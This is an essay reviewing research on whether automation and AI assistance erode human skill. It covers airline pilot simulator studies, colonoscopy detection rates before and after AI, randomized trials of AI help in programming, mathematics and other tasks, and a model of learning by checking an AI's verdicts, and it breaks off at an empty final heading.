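On a modern airliner, the autopilot moves the controls, a "flight director" shows which control movements to make, and a flight management computer follows a route the crew entered in advance. *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) tested 16 working Boeing 747 pilots with these systems switched off in various combinations. The pilots averaged almost 18,000 hours of flying, most of it in automated aircraft. Each spent about five hours on the experiment, flying a NASA simulator into an airport that most had never used. A copilot working with the researchers did routine tasks on request but gave no advice.

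The pilots' hand-eye skills held up well. All 16 had trained thoroughly in flying by hand from the basic instruments, but only two still practised it with both the autopilot and the flight director off. Even so, when they flew this way on the arrival, they missed 7 of 48 assigned speeds by more than 10 knots, compared with 4 of 48 when the automation was flying, a difference that could easily be chance. They had more trouble holding their speed when they had to abandon a landing and climb away, which is a busier phase of flight.

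The pilots' navigation was much worse. Casner and colleagues took away the flight management computer and asked them to navigate by radio beacons, which none of them still practised. Nearly all could tune the equipment and reach the beacon. After that, four pilots failed to set the final approach course printed on their chart, seven misjudged the point at which to abandon the landing, and three descended below the published minimum altitude. Some read an altitude from the chart, said it aloud, and then did not descend to it. Only one pilot completed the exercise without a significant error. The pilots still knew how to work the equipment but had trouble keeping track of where they were and what came next.

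Casner and colleagues also secretly disabled the system that warns of instrument failures, then made instruments fail. When an altimeter began to lag, all 16 pilots remarked that something was wrong, but five did not check it against the other altimeters, and all five strayed from their altitude. When every airspeed reading was false, 15 of the 16 flew slowly enough to set off the stall warning, and half set it off at least four times.

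These results fit the finding by Arthur and colleagues that cognitive skills fade more than physical ones. They are also discouraging for programmers, whose work is much more like diagnosing a false altimeter reading than like steering. Ordinary refresher training did not seem to help. Pilots who said they sometimes practised puzzling instrument readings did no better than the rest, possibly because airlines rehearse only a few familiar failures. Programmers who practised on a fixed set of planted bugs might have the same problem.

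### Wandering minds

About every two minutes, a researcher asked each pilot to classify their current thoughts. Pilots reported thoughts unrelated to the flight 20 per cent of the time when the flight management computer was navigating and 5 per cent when they were navigating themselves. Pilots whose minds wandered more tended to make more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56). Those whose minds wandered more over the whole session also tended to set off more stall warnings when the airspeed readings failed (a correlation of 0.76). Mind-wandering was not associated with errors in flying by hand.

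Casner and colleagues suggest that the weaker pilots had fallen out of the habit of following the flight while the computer navigated. Airlines expect crews to follow it, for example by making their own rough calculation when the computer works out where to begin the descent. A pilot who skips this calculation is passively approving the computer's answer instead of checking it. If the suggestion is right, people can keep a cognitive skill by attentively supervising a machine that does the task. This study comes closer than any other study of professionals to showing that the manner of supervising matters.

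But the correlation doesn't establish whether mind wandering erodes skill, because Casner and colleagues measured the wandering and the errors on the same day. A pilot who was tired or distractible that day would have daydreamed more and missed more turns, even with intact navigation skills. Weak skills could also cause the wandering, if pilots who find navigation difficult are quicker to leave it to the computer and think about something else.

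The study cannot show that any of these pilots got worse, because nobody had recorded how well they once navigated or how attentively they supervised the automation during their years of ordinary flying. Because the study had only 16 pilots, the true correlation between mind wandering and navigation errors could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.8.

### Recent practice and long experience

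Larger studies have tested whether pilots fly better by hand if they have done it recently. *Flying the Needles* (Haslbeck and Hörmann, 2016) tested 126 pilots chosen at random from a European airline. The short-haul pilots had made about 16 landings in the previous month, and the long-haul pilots two or three. Each pilot flew a simulated approach to Munich in gusty wind and low cloud, without the autopilot or flight director.

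The short-haul first officers stayed closer to the ideal path than the long-haul captains, even though the captains averaged about 15,000 hours of flying, more than four times as many. Recent practice predicted performance better than total experience or time since flight school. If debugging is similar, twenty years of writing code by hand would do less to preserve a programmer's debugging skill than she might expect.

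*The Loss of Manual Flying Skills in Pilots of Highly Automated Airliners* (Ebbatson, 2009) found much the same among 66 Boeing 737 pilots. They had to fly an approach by hand with one engine shut down and then abandon the landing. Their performance, including how well they held their speed, depended more on how much they had flown by hand recently than over their careers. They had flown an average of only three approaches by hand in the previous month. An examiner rated 22 per cent of the pilots as tolerable but notably weak, although all had just passed a routine licence check. Unlike the resuscitation instructors, most were aware of a problem, and 77 per cent said that flying highly automated aircraft had made their manual skills worse.

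Pilots often choose whether to fly an approach by hand, so the better ones may do it more often. Haslbeck and Hörmann's comparison is less open to this objection, because the number of landings depended mainly on a pilot's fleet. But the fleets differed in other ways. Haslbeck, Hoermann and Gontar (2018) point out in *Stirring the Pot* that the long-haul pilots flew the Airbus A340 instead of the A320, although Airbus designed the two to handle alike.

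Their later analysis of the same flights raises the possibility that differences in effort explain some of the gap. Some pilots corrected sideways drift constantly, while others left a small, steady error alone, which takes less work. Leaving the error alone was more common among the long-haul pilots (47 per cent of cases, against 35 per cent). All the pilots had instructions to fly as accurately as they could, but some may have settled for an approach that was good enough.

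These results seem to conflict with the finding that hand-eye skills survive automation, probably because Casner and colleagues counted only large errors, while Haslbeck and Hörmann measured small deviations. Pilots who are out of practice can fly a less precise approach that is still safe.

Neither of the larger studies shows how watching automation affects pilots' skill. Haslbeck and Hörmann blame flight deck automation in their subtitle, but both of their fleets were automated, and the pilots differed mainly in how often they landed. Their result supports Bainbridge's point that people must use skills to keep them. It doesn't show whether attentive watching can partly replace that use.

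### Endoscopists before and after AI

The best-known evidence from medicine concerns colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to check the large bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. A doctor's adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which they find at least one, and doctors with higher rates prevent more cancer. AI systems mark suspected growths on the screen.

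Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced such a system in late 2021. The system was then on for some days and off for others, so the same doctors still did some examinations without it. Budzyń and colleagues compared 795 examinations from the three months or so before the AI was introduced with 648 unaided ones from the three months after. They left out each centre's first 100 examinations after the introduction, when the doctors were still getting used to the system. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and averaged nearly 28 years of experience.

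The detection rate without AI fell from 28.4 to 22.4 per cent. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the drop runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation. The study measured unaided performance in real patients both before and after AI was introduced, a comparison that none of the studies of pilots made.

However, the study had no comparison centres that continued without AI, so anything else that changed that winter could look like an effect of the AI.

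Patients in the second period were slightly younger, and younger people have fewer adenomas, but more of the patients were men, who have more. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for sex and for whether patients were over 60, and the fall remained. This makes it less likely that differences between the patients explain the fall, but doesn't rule it out, because the records did not give the reason for the examination in more than a third of cases.

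The workload also increased. Poland suspended its national colonoscopy screening programme at the start of 2022, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of examinations in the study rose from 795 to 1,382, counting those done with AI. Busier doctors may look less carefully, and the study did not record how long they spent looking. Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that the extra work could have affected the result, and they could not rule this out.

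The detection rate in examinations done with AI was 25.3 per cent, higher than the unaided rate in the same months but no higher than the rate before the AI arrived. In randomised trials, AI has raised detection by about eight percentage points on average. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that those trials exaggerate the benefit because the doctors in them had become worse at working without AI. But a change in the patients or the workload could also explain the results, since it would have lowered detection both with and without AI.

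The fall was uneven as well. Detection dropped from 37.5 to 22.4 per cent among the five women in the group and from 25.2 to 22.4 per cent among the 14 men, though the men's fall could be chance. The centre with the highest initial rate had the largest fall. Budzyń and colleagues accept that part of this could be regression to the mean, where an unusually good spell is followed by an ordinary one.

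### Ability or effort?

Even if the AI did cause the fall, the doctors may not have lost any ability. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that people who rely on AI become "less motivated, less focused, and less responsible" when they work without it. Such a doctor could still recognise an adenoma if she looked for it.

The timing also suggests that the doctors made less effort rather than lost skill. They did almost as many unaided examinations after the AI arrived as before, so they were still practising. Three months is very little time for someone with decades of experience to lose a skill. Budzyń and colleagues use this point to argue that the doctors' skills would not have changed for unrelated reasons during the study. But if the skills are that stable, it is hard to see how the AI could have eroded them so quickly.

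A change in habits is more plausible. Budzyń and colleagues cite an experiment in which doctors moved their eyes less during colonoscopy when an AI was marking growths. A doctor who gets used to waiting for the marks may keep searching less widely on days without them. Budzyń and colleagues also describe a mammography experiment in which readers detected less when they expected AI support. Expecting help can evidently make people less thorough even without a long period of disuse.

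In a letter about the study, also titled *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) propose a more benign reading, which they call skill reallocation. Doctors who can count on the AI to spot growths may focus on other things, such as making sure they expose the whole bowel lining. They consider this unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills doctors need when the AI is missing or wrong.

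They recommend regular periods of work with the AI switched off, and separate records of performance with and without it. The separate records would be useful, but switching the AI off may not be enough, because the Polish doctors already did about half of their examinations without it and their detection still fell. Replying to van de Sande and colleagues and other critics, Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori called their study hypothesis-generating and said the field needs rigorous trials to establish whether the effect is real.

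### A longer study found no decline

By contrast, a Japanese study, *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025), found that detection without AI did not decline in the three years after a single centre installed AI in half of its examination rooms. The study compared 4,712 examinations by 53 endoscopists, matching patients examined with AI to similar patients examined without it. Doctors who had been good at finding adenomas before the AI arrived got better at finding them unaided, and the others stayed about the same.

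Three years should have been long enough to reveal any rapid loss of skill from using AI. The doctors may even have learned from seeing what the AI marked. But every doctor at the centre worked alongside AI, so nobody knows how much they would have improved without it. The study also excluded novices, whose skills might be the most affected.

Henry and East suggest in a letter, *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), that the AI may have done a different kind of harm by drawing doctors' attention to trivial growths at the expense of dangerous ones. Doctors in the Japanese study found invasive cancer about twice as often in examinations without AI as in those with it. In *Reply to Henry and East* (2026), Okumura and colleagues answer that the cancers were few and mostly large, so AI would have made little difference to finding them, and that the two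 groups of patients probably differed in ways the matching missed. Even if Henry and East are right, the doctors would have been distracted while the AI was on, which is not the same as losing a skill.

A much larger American study measured what doctors achieved with AI devices available, so it does not show whether their unaided skill changed. *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels* (Calafiore, 2026) reports that detection rose from 50.7 to 54.9 per cent at veterans' hospitals that received the devices and slipped from 51.8 to 51.1 per cent at those that did not. The study covered more than 334,000 colonoscopies and, unlike the Polish study, had a comparison group. An accompanying editorial warned that a device could act as a crutch for trainees and hide a lack of skill until someone took it away.

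### Which failure did each study find?

The table shows which of the three failures each design could have detected.

| Study | Losing track | Deferring to the aid | Lost competence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Casner and colleagues | Yes, but keeping track was also one of the skills on test | Only in part, through the disabled warning system | Showed weak skills, but not whether they had declined |
| Ebbatson; Haslbeck and Hörmann | Unlikely, since pilots flew by hand throughout | No, the aids were off | Showed differences between pilots, but not decline |
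| Budzyń and colleagues | No, the doctor always controlled the camera | Not directly, though a habit of waiting for marks could persist | Showed a decline in results, but not whether its cause was ability, effort or circumstances |
| Okumura and colleagues | No, for the same reason | Not directly | Could have shown a decline, and found none |
| The mammography experiment | No | Yes, as reliance on expected help | No |

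The navigation results are the hardest to classify, because losing track of where the aircraft is could reflect either a temporary lapse or a lost skill. In most settings it would be a lapse, caused by not having watched. But these pilots were navigating for themselves, so they had good reason to keep track and still failed. They may have lost the skill of keeping track without a computer.

Researchers could separate ability from effort in colonoscopy by testing doctors on the same recorded examinations before and after months of work with AI. The patients would be identical, workload would not matter, and the doctors would presumably try because they would know it was a test. If they missed more adenomas the second time, lost skill would be the natural explanation.

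None of these studies assigned professionals to active correction or passive approval, so they can't show whether the way people supervise affects their skill. Nobody recorded whether the Polish doctors searched the screen themselves before looking at the AI's marks, or how often the 747 pilots had done the rough calculations their airlines expected. An airline could test this by randomly assigning some crews to write down their own estimate of the descent point before seeing the computer's, and others to accept the computer's figure. It would then test both groups' navigation without the computer at the start and again a year later.

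## What do trials of AI assistance show about later unaided work?

Other differences between people, or other changes at the same time, could explain the results of the studies of pilots and doctors. Trials of AI assistance avoid this problem by assigning the AI at random. Typically, one group does a task with an AI and another does it without, then both do similar work unaided. If few people drop out, a difference in the unaided work is probably an effect of having had the AI.

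But researchers usually randomize only who gets the AI. Participants choose whether to copy its answers, question them or ignore them, and the claims about correction and approval concern that choice.

### Learning a new library

*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) reports the trial closest to the programmer's situation. The 52 participants used Python every week but had never used Trio, a Python library for writing programs that do several things at once. More than half had been coding for at least seven years. They had up to 35 minutes to write two short programs with Trio, one of which was a timer that prints each passing second while other functions run. Everyone had written instructions and web search. Half also had an assistant based on GPT-4o, which had access to their code and would write the whole solution if asked. Everyone then took a quiz on Trio without AI.

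According to Anthropic, where Tamkin works, the programmers who had used AI averaged 50 per cent on the quiz and the others averaged 67 per cent. (The paper gives the gap as 4.15 points out of 27, which is nearer 15 percentage points than 17.) The effect size was 0.74 standard deviations, so an average programmer from the AI group would have ranked below about 77 per cent of those who coded by hand. The AI group was not significantly faster, although everyone in it finished both programs, while four of the 26 programmers who coded by hand ran out of time on the second.

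The gap was widest on questions about debugging and narrowest on questions about reading code. Shen and Tamkin had not planned this breakdown, but it fits what each group had practised. Both groups read plenty of code, while the hand-coders ran into a median of three errors and the AI users only one. Some of those errors could teach material on the quiz. For example, Python gives a warning when a program calls an asynchronous function without waiting for it to finish, and a programmer who gets the warning has to learn how Trio handles waiting. The students who taught ChatGPT in Chen and colleagues' experiment similarly had few bugs to learn from.

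If the same holds at work, a programmer who mostly reads an AI's code will become familiar with a new library without learning to find bugs in programs that use it.

### Six ways of using the AI

Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted 24 of the 26 AI users into six groups.

| How they used the AI | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write the code, then asked questions to understand the code | 2 | 24 min | 86% |
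| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and fixed errors themselves | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
| Had it write everything | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Asked a question or two, then handed over the rest | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Repeatedly asked it to debug or verify the code | 4 | 31 min | 24% |

The four people in the last row look the most diligent. They took the longest, made between 5 and 15 requests each, and kept returning to whether the code worked. Yet they scored lower than the people who had the AI write everything. They were heavily involved in verification, but they relied on the AI to do the checking. One debugging request, for example, began "Does that look right?" A programmer who has a second AI review the first one's code, and passes feedback between them until neither reports a problem, may be just as busy and learn as little.

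Like the delegators, the two people in the top row began by having the AI write the code. They then asked it questions until they understood the code, and scored 86 per cent. An observer would find it hard to tell the two approaches apart, because both produce finished code written by the AI.

Typing out the AI's code by hand did not help either. Nine of the AI users did this, and nine pasted the code into their programs. The typists took longer, but their quiz scores were not notably different. In ICAP's terms, copying out code is active but not constructive.

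The 12 people in the top three rows mostly scored about as well as those who coded by hand. Engaged use of the AI seems to have avoided a loss but produced little gain, except for the two people who scored 86 per cent.

These comparisons suggest, but can't prove, that what people do with an AI matters more than how busy they are. The groups are tiny, but chance is not the main difficulty. The effect size implies that individual scores had a standard deviation of about 21 percentage points, so the averages of a group of two and a group of four would often differ by about 18 points through luck alone. The gap between 86 and 24 is 62 points, which is probably more than luck even though it is the widest of 15 possible comparisons between groups.

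The larger problem is that the programmers chose how to use the AI. A programmer who is lost will repeatedly ask it to fix the code, take a long time and do badly on the quiz, but she would have done badly however she had used the AI. One who grasps the code quickly has attention to spare for asking why it works. Shen and Tamkin also defined the groups after watching what people did. Anthropic's summary therefore says that the analysis "does not draw a causal link" between the patterns and learning.

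To establish whether the way people use AI affects their later unaided work, researchers would have to assign people to different ways of using it, for instance by giving everyone the same AI-generated code and requiring half of them to question it.

### Taking answers and giving up

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three much larger experiments, with 1,222 people in all, on skills that adults already have to some degree. In the first, people recruited online worked through 12 problems with fractions. One group had GPT-5 in a sidebar, supplied with each problem and its solution, so they could get the solution just by typing "answer?". The researchers then removed the AI without warning, and both groups did three more problems. The second experiment added a short test at the start, and the third used reading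 comprehension questions from practice material for the SAT, an American university entrance exam.

Participants could skip any problem. Because there was no penalty for wrong answers, Liu and colleagues treat skipping as a sign that someone had stopped trying. The table shows the results for the final three problems, after the AI was removed.

| Experiment | People analysed | Solved: AI group | Solved: control group | Skipped: AI group | Skipped: control group |
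|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Fractions | 305 | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| 2. Fractions, with a test at the start | 585 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| 3. Reading | 168 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The AI group solved significantly fewer problems in all three experiments and skipped significantly more in the first and third. The gap in the first experiment is probably too large, because Liu and colleagues excluded people who solved fewer than 3 of the 12 practice problems, and people with the AI could pass by copying. This removed 43 of the 163 controls and only 6 of the 191 AI users, so the weakest people were removed mainly from the control group. The second experiment based exclusions on the opening test instead, and the gap between the groups was 6 points, compared with 17 in the first.

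Even if everyone behind the AI group's extra skipping, compared with the controls, would otherwise have found the right answer, that skipping would account for about half of the gap in each experiment. The rest must come from wrong answers, so effort explains part of the loss, as it may have in the Polish colonoscopy study, but not all of it.

The remainder is unlikely to be skill decay, because the experiments lasted about 15 minutes and Arthur and colleagues found no average loss of skill within a day. More likely, the control group had just warmed up by practising fractions for several minutes, with the correct solution on screen after each mistake, while many of the AI users had spent that time copying answers. Liu and colleagues tested people immediately, so they don't know whether the difference would have lasted even a few hours.

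### What chance decided and what people chose

At the end of the second experiment, Liu and colleagues asked people in the AI group how they had used it. The 189 who said they had mainly taken answers solved 65 per cent of the final problems. The 82 who said they had asked for hints or clarifications solved 76 per cent, almost the same as the control group's 77 per cent. Those who took answers skipped 13 per cent of the problems, while those who asked for hints skipped 5 per cent.

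Liu and colleagues caution that these differences are "not necessarily causal", so they don't establish that taking answers does the damage or that taking hints is harmless. The remaining 37 people, who said they had not used the AI at all, had practised in nearly the same way as the control group. Yet they solved 89 per cent of the final problems, 12 points more than the controls. The AI is unlikely to have caused this gap. The most likely reason is that people who turn down the AI's answers are better at fractions, or more determined. Self-selection can therefore produce a gap as large as the one between the answer-takers and the controls, which was also 12 points.

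Liu and colleagues point out that the groups scored similarly on the opening test, but its three easy problems would not have distinguished people who were good at fractions from people who were adequate.

Random assignment allows a fairer estimate. About 12 per cent of the control group would presumably also have ignored an AI if given one, so the 6-point gap between the full groups must come from the other 88 per cent. Dividing 6 by 0.88 gives an average loss of about 7 points among people who used the AI. How much of that loss came from taking answers and how much from taking hints is unknown, because people were not randomly assigned to do one or the other.

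Later research has the same difficulty. In *The Impact of AI Usage and Informativeness on Skill Development*, Wu, Yao and colleagues (2026) found that heavy AI users did worse on a logical reasoning task than comparable peers, while light users did about as well as matched people who did not use it. Matching makes the comparison fairer, but it only accounts for differences the researchers measured.

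In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people solved logic puzzles alone, then with an AI available at a price, then alone again. In the last phase, those who had asked for help got 3.42 puzzle items right per minute, compared with 3.86 for those who hadn't. This difference may not be due to the AI, because people who find puzzles hard are more likely to pay for help. The researchers set the price at random, which could help separate the AI's effect from differences between users and non-users, but this comparison doesn't use that randomization.

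In the same experiment, AI users' scores with help overestimated how well they would do alone by 0.22 items a minute, whereas the other participants' scores underestimated it. The mismatch was worse in *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026), in which people played a board game with and without an AI. Among 97 people, those who did better with the AI tended to do worse without it (a correlation of −0.31). The people who had had help showed no reliable advantage once it was gone, but they rated their unaided play as more successful than the comparison group rated its own. An employer who chose supervisors by their output with the AI could end up with those least able to manage without it.

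### Changing the tool

Researchers can avoid self-selection by assigning people to different AIs, one of which makes it harder to take answers. Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024) did this with nearly a thousand pupils at a high school in Turkey, in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*. The trial covered about fifty classes and four 90-minute mathematics sessions, according to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*. Some pupils practised with an ordinary chatbot based on GPT-4, some with a version set up as a tutor, and some with no AI.

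Pupils with the ordinary chatbot did 48 per cent better on the practice problems than pupils without AI, but 17 per cent worse on an exam where nobody could use AI. The tutor gave hints without giving the answer, according to KQED's *Kids who use ChatGPT as a study assistant do worse on tests*. Pupils who used it did 127 per cent better in practice, and their exam results showed little or no harm.

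This is stronger evidence than that from the hint-takers in Liu's experiment, because the pupils did not choose their chatbot. It suggests that people learn more when an AI leaves part of the work to them. However, the chatbots may have differed in other ways. The tutor helped far more during practice, so its guidance may have been better.

The tutor also produced no lasting benefit. Pupils who used it scored more than twice as high in practice as those who worked without AI, but they did no better or worse on the exam. No AI tested here improved exam results. The pupils without AI were doing mathematics in the usual way, which was already good practice.

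People may also rely on an AI more over time, which a single session cannot show. INSEAD Knowledge, a business school's magazine, reports on a 12-week chess course in which some students could ask an AI for help freely. They asked about five times a game in the first week and 11 times a game by the last, even though they knew about the risk to their learning. Other students, who got help only when the system provided it, improved steadily. Similarly, a programmer who intends to question her AI's code may do so at first but stop within a few months.

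The tool can also be changed to tell people whether they were right. *What Human-AI Interaction Leaves Behind* (2026) reanalyses an experiment by Cabitza and Vicente, in which 289 medical students made simulated diagnoses. Some got only the AI's advice, some also saw how confident it was, and some learned after each case whether they and the AI had been correct. All then worked without AI on cases that depended on a criterion nobody had told them about. Cabitza and Vicente concluded that what the students learned depended on the kind of support they had.

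Bainbridge thought an operator needs feedback on each case, so this is the right thing to test. But the correct answer to all those later cases was "positive", so students who had only become more inclined to say "positive" would have scored just as well as students who had discovered the criterion.

### Trials that found no loss

Several trials have found that people did no worse after using AI. The largest of these with professionals is *GenAI as an Exoskeleton*, by Wiles, Krayer and colleagues. It gave data science problems to management consultants at the Boston Consulting Group, most of whom had little or no coding experience. Half had ChatGPT (GPT-4) and some training in using it. The others had training in using Google and websites such as Stack Overflow, where programmers answer one another's questions. The consultants had 90 minutes for each of two tasks, and 487 completed both.

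ChatGPT raised consultants' scores by 49 percentage points on a coding task, 20 on statistics and 18 on prediction. On coding, it brought them to within 14 points of the firm's data scientists. Everyone then answered five technical questions without ChatGPT, and the consultants who had used it earlier did as well as those who hadn't. Wiles and colleagues compare the AI to an exoskeleton, which strengthens its wearer only while it is worn.

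The consultants were closer to being supervisors than most people in these trials. Wiles and colleagues had designed the problems so that ChatGPT would get them wrong on its own, and people who did well had to steer it and correct its work. If correcting an AI teaches the person who does it, they should have learned something. They may have, since the comparison group was also learning from its own attempts and both groups could have gained equally. The five questions were also rather general, and one only asked for the chance of three heads in three coin tosses. Still, after several hours of making a fallible AI produce good work, the consultants knew no more than colleagues who had struggled with search engines.

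Using GPT-4 also did not make the consultants better judges of what it could do. Wiles and colleagues asked all participants how likely GPT-4 was to solve various problems. On the four problems it could not solve, the consultants who had just used it rated its chances 5 to 10 points higher than the others did. This added confidence is a problem for supervisors, who need to know where an AI is likely to fail.

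Karny, Mayer and colleagues (2024), in *Learning with AI Assistance*, studied a very different task, a 16-minute computer game, and found that AI help neither harmed nor improved later unaided play. The 189 players moved a square around a circle to catch drifting targets of different values, and an AI could suggest where to click next. Some players had the suggestions throughout, some never, and some for only the first or second half. Players who had them throughout scored about 10 per cent higher than those who never did. Players who lost them halfway then scored lower than before, but no lower than players who had never had them.

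The AI's suggestions replaced only the planning, so players still practised judging the movement of the targets and making every click. Karny and colleagues think that the game's reliance on quick perception may explain why they found no loss, and that people might come to depend on an AI more in strategic tasks. Similarly, the 747 pilots in the study by Casner and colleagues controlled the plane well by hand but navigated poorly. The game is therefore weak evidence that programmers would keep their skills if an AI did both the planning and the typing.

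Using an AI can help people learn. In *Learning not cheating* (Lira, Rogers and colleagues, 2025), people who practised writing cover letters with an AI improved more on a test the next day than those who practised alone, although they spent less time and typed less. In a second experiment, people who only read a letter written by the AI, without being able to edit it, learned as much as those who used the tool.

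Those who only read a good example still learned from it, which suggests that accepting an AI's work need not harm skill. A cover letter may be an unusually favourable case, because its structure and tone are visible on the page and a reader can imitate them. Much of what a programmer needs to know to debug code is not visible in code that works, since they can read a finished function without learning which other versions would have failed, or why.

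Another experiment, *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026), found no sign that using an AI on a workplace problem harmed people's answers to later questions about it. People with less education answered slightly better if they had used the AI. But the questions were about the task people had just finished and the cause they had proposed for the problem, and according to the paper, the results do not measure "durable skill formation".

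The trials' results differ partly because of what the people without AI were doing. Pupils practising mathematics and programmers working through errors in Trio were learning efficiently, so people who let an AI do the work fell behind them. Consultants searching the web for help with unfamiliar data science, or people writing cover letters with no model to follow, may have been learning little, so AI users would have missed out on less learning.

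### Receiving help and giving feedback

Almost all of these trials measured what people learned about something new to them within a single session. The fraction and reading experiments are partial exceptions, but they too ended within 15 minutes. *Verification Learning Theory* (Trattner, 2026) describes one of the longer studies, by Rani and colleagues, in which people discussed dubious claims with an AI over four weeks. They judged the claims better with the AI's help, but their unaided accuracy on new claims fell over the month. The study had no comparison group, so boredom or harder claims could also explain the fall.

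The trials also tested people who did a task with an AI's help, not supervisors who judge work the AI has done. Some of these people still behaved much like passive approvers, because they pasted in the AI's code without examining it. Their low scores are a reason to expect that novices who only approve an AI's work will fail to acquire the skill. The trials did not follow anyone long enough to show whether experts who do the same will lose theirs.

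There is even less evidence about active correction. The consultants had to correct ChatGPT to do well, but Wiles and colleagues did not compare people who corrected it with people who did not. In every other trial, the AI was usually right or people were free to accept its answers, and nobody was asked to find its mistakes and say how to fix them.

These trials also compared people who had an AI with people who did the work by hand, so they bear on whether a company should use AI at all. A company that has already decided to use it needs to know whether its programmers should explain what is wrong with the AI's code or may simply accept it, which none of these trials tested. Experiments that make people commit to a judgment before they see the AI's answer come closer to testing this.

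Even so, evidence about learning new things matters for experts, because their field keeps changing. Most of the programmers in Shen and Tamkin's study had years of experience, and at every level of experience those who used AI learned less about Trio on average. An expert in their position could keep everything she knows about debugging and still become worse at her job, because when a program fails and the AI is unavailable, the fault may lie in a library she never learned, even though she has approved code that uses it hundreds of times.

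## Is checking enough, or must the person explain?

A company whose programmers supervise a coding AI could ask them to do more than click "accept". The programmers could fix faults without comment, explain each fix, or write down their own verdict on a change before seeing the AI's. Explaining takes longest, so the company would want to know whether it protects their skill better than the alternatives. That depends on which part of the task keeps them skilled.

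### Four accounts of what protects skill

One possible explanation is that people make more effort when they feel responsible for a pupil. Chase and colleagues thought this feeling made children study harder. On this account, a programmer keeps her skill because she wants the AI to improve and works to help it. She need not explain her reasons, as long as she believes the AI will learn from her corrections.

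If recall from memory protects skill, correcting an AI's mistake without explaining the correction should help about as much as correcting and explaining it. Explaining with the AI's notes open should help little, because the person can read the notes instead of recalling what they know.

On the depth account, she has to work out why the code fails. Yan and Gašević (2026) propose a theory of this kind in *Agentivism*. To learn from an AI's output, they argue, a learner must verify it and also rebuild the answer as her own, so that she can say why it is right, recognise when it would fail and adapt it to a new case. They predict that people who re-explain or transform what an AI produces will remember more than people who accept it or edit it lightly. The theory is conceptual, and they do not specify how much rebuilding is enough.

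The last account is that checking alone preserves skill. A programmer who has checked the code herself has had the practice she needs, and writing out her reasons adds nothing.

| Account | Explained correction | Silent correction | Judging before seeing the AI's answer | Approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsibility for a pupil | Helps if she thinks the AI will learn from it | Helps on the same condition | Does not help, because she is teaching nobody | Does not help |
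| Recall from memory | Helps if she explains without notes | Helps about as much | Helps | Does not help |
| Depth of explanation | Helps most | Helps less, unless she reasons it through privately | Helps only if she works out her reasons | Does not help |
| Checking | Helps | Helps as much | Helps as much | Hardly helps |

All four accounts predict that explained correction will protect skill better than approval. An experiment that compared only those two could therefore show that explaining works without showing why, and the company might pay for written explanations when a quick verdict would have been enough. Their predictions differ for silent correction and for judging first, so testing those would help show which accounts are true, though more than one could be.

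### Verification Learning Theory

In October 2026, Trattner developed the account of learning by checking into a detailed mathematical model called Verification Learning Theory. The model covers people who practise judging whether evidence supports a claim. An AI gives its verdict on each claim, the person answers, and then a separate source gives a correct explanation.

Suppose an AI is asked whether a sports drink improves the performance of adults who rarely exercise, and the only evidence is a trial in trained athletes. The AI answers that the evidence is insufficient. Someone who trusts the AI can copy this verdict without reading about the trial. But if she is asked which change to the trial would alter the verdict, she can't copy the answer and has to consider whether the people in the trial resemble the people in the claim. Trattner calls the first kind of task "copyable" and the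 second "check-requiring". If a review form asks whether a code change is correct, the reviewer can copy the answer from the AI's notes. If it lists four inputs and asks which would break the function, she has to check, unless she passes the question to the AI.

In the model, a person's decision to check depends partly on how reliable she thinks the AI is:

perceived reliability = (κρ₀ + m) / (κ + n)

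Here ρ₀ is the reliability she was told to expect, *n* is the number of the AI's verdicts she has seen, and *m* is the number that proved right. The symbol κ is the weight she gives to what she was told, measured in verdicts. For example, if she hears that the AI is right 80 per cent of the time and gives this as much weight as ten verdicts, she starts at 0.8. After 20 verdicts that all prove right, her estimate is (10 × 0.8 + 20) / (10 + 20), or about 0.93. If she never catches a mistake, her estimate keeps rising towards 1, even if she was warned that the AI makes them.

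In the model, the person checks, by assumption, whenever the task requires it. When she could copy the AI's answer instead, she checks less often if the AI seems more reliable or checking takes more effort, and more often if she is more confident in her own judgment.

Each case then strengthens her grasp of the rule that decides it, such as "a finding may not hold for people unlike those studied". If she checks, she gains 1 unit of practice, even if she reaches the wrong answer. If she only reads the explanation afterwards, she gains a much smaller amount, ε. Suppose she checks 20 per cent of the time and ε is 0.1. She then gains an average of 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.28 units per case, or 14 units after 50 cases. If the task forced her to check every case, she would gain 50 units.

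In the model, strength grows with the logarithm of accumulated practice, so this does not make her 3.6 times worse. The traces also fade, and they fade faster if she adds them while the rule is still fresh in her memory. Traces from checks spread over several weeks therefore last longer than those from the same number of checks made in a day.

In the model, people learn less from a more accurate assistant, which Trattner calls the accuracy paradox. If the AI improves and the same person checks only 5 per cent of cases, her average gain falls from 0.28 to 0.145, although she still reads a correct explanation every time. The paradox disappears when the task forces a check, because whether she checks no longer depends on her trust in the AI.

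The model also implies that effort alone doesn't help. A task that takes just as long but can still be done by copying should leave people no better at judging claims. If so, the extra time people spend on behalf of a pupil helps only when they spend it checking.

### What the theory leaves open

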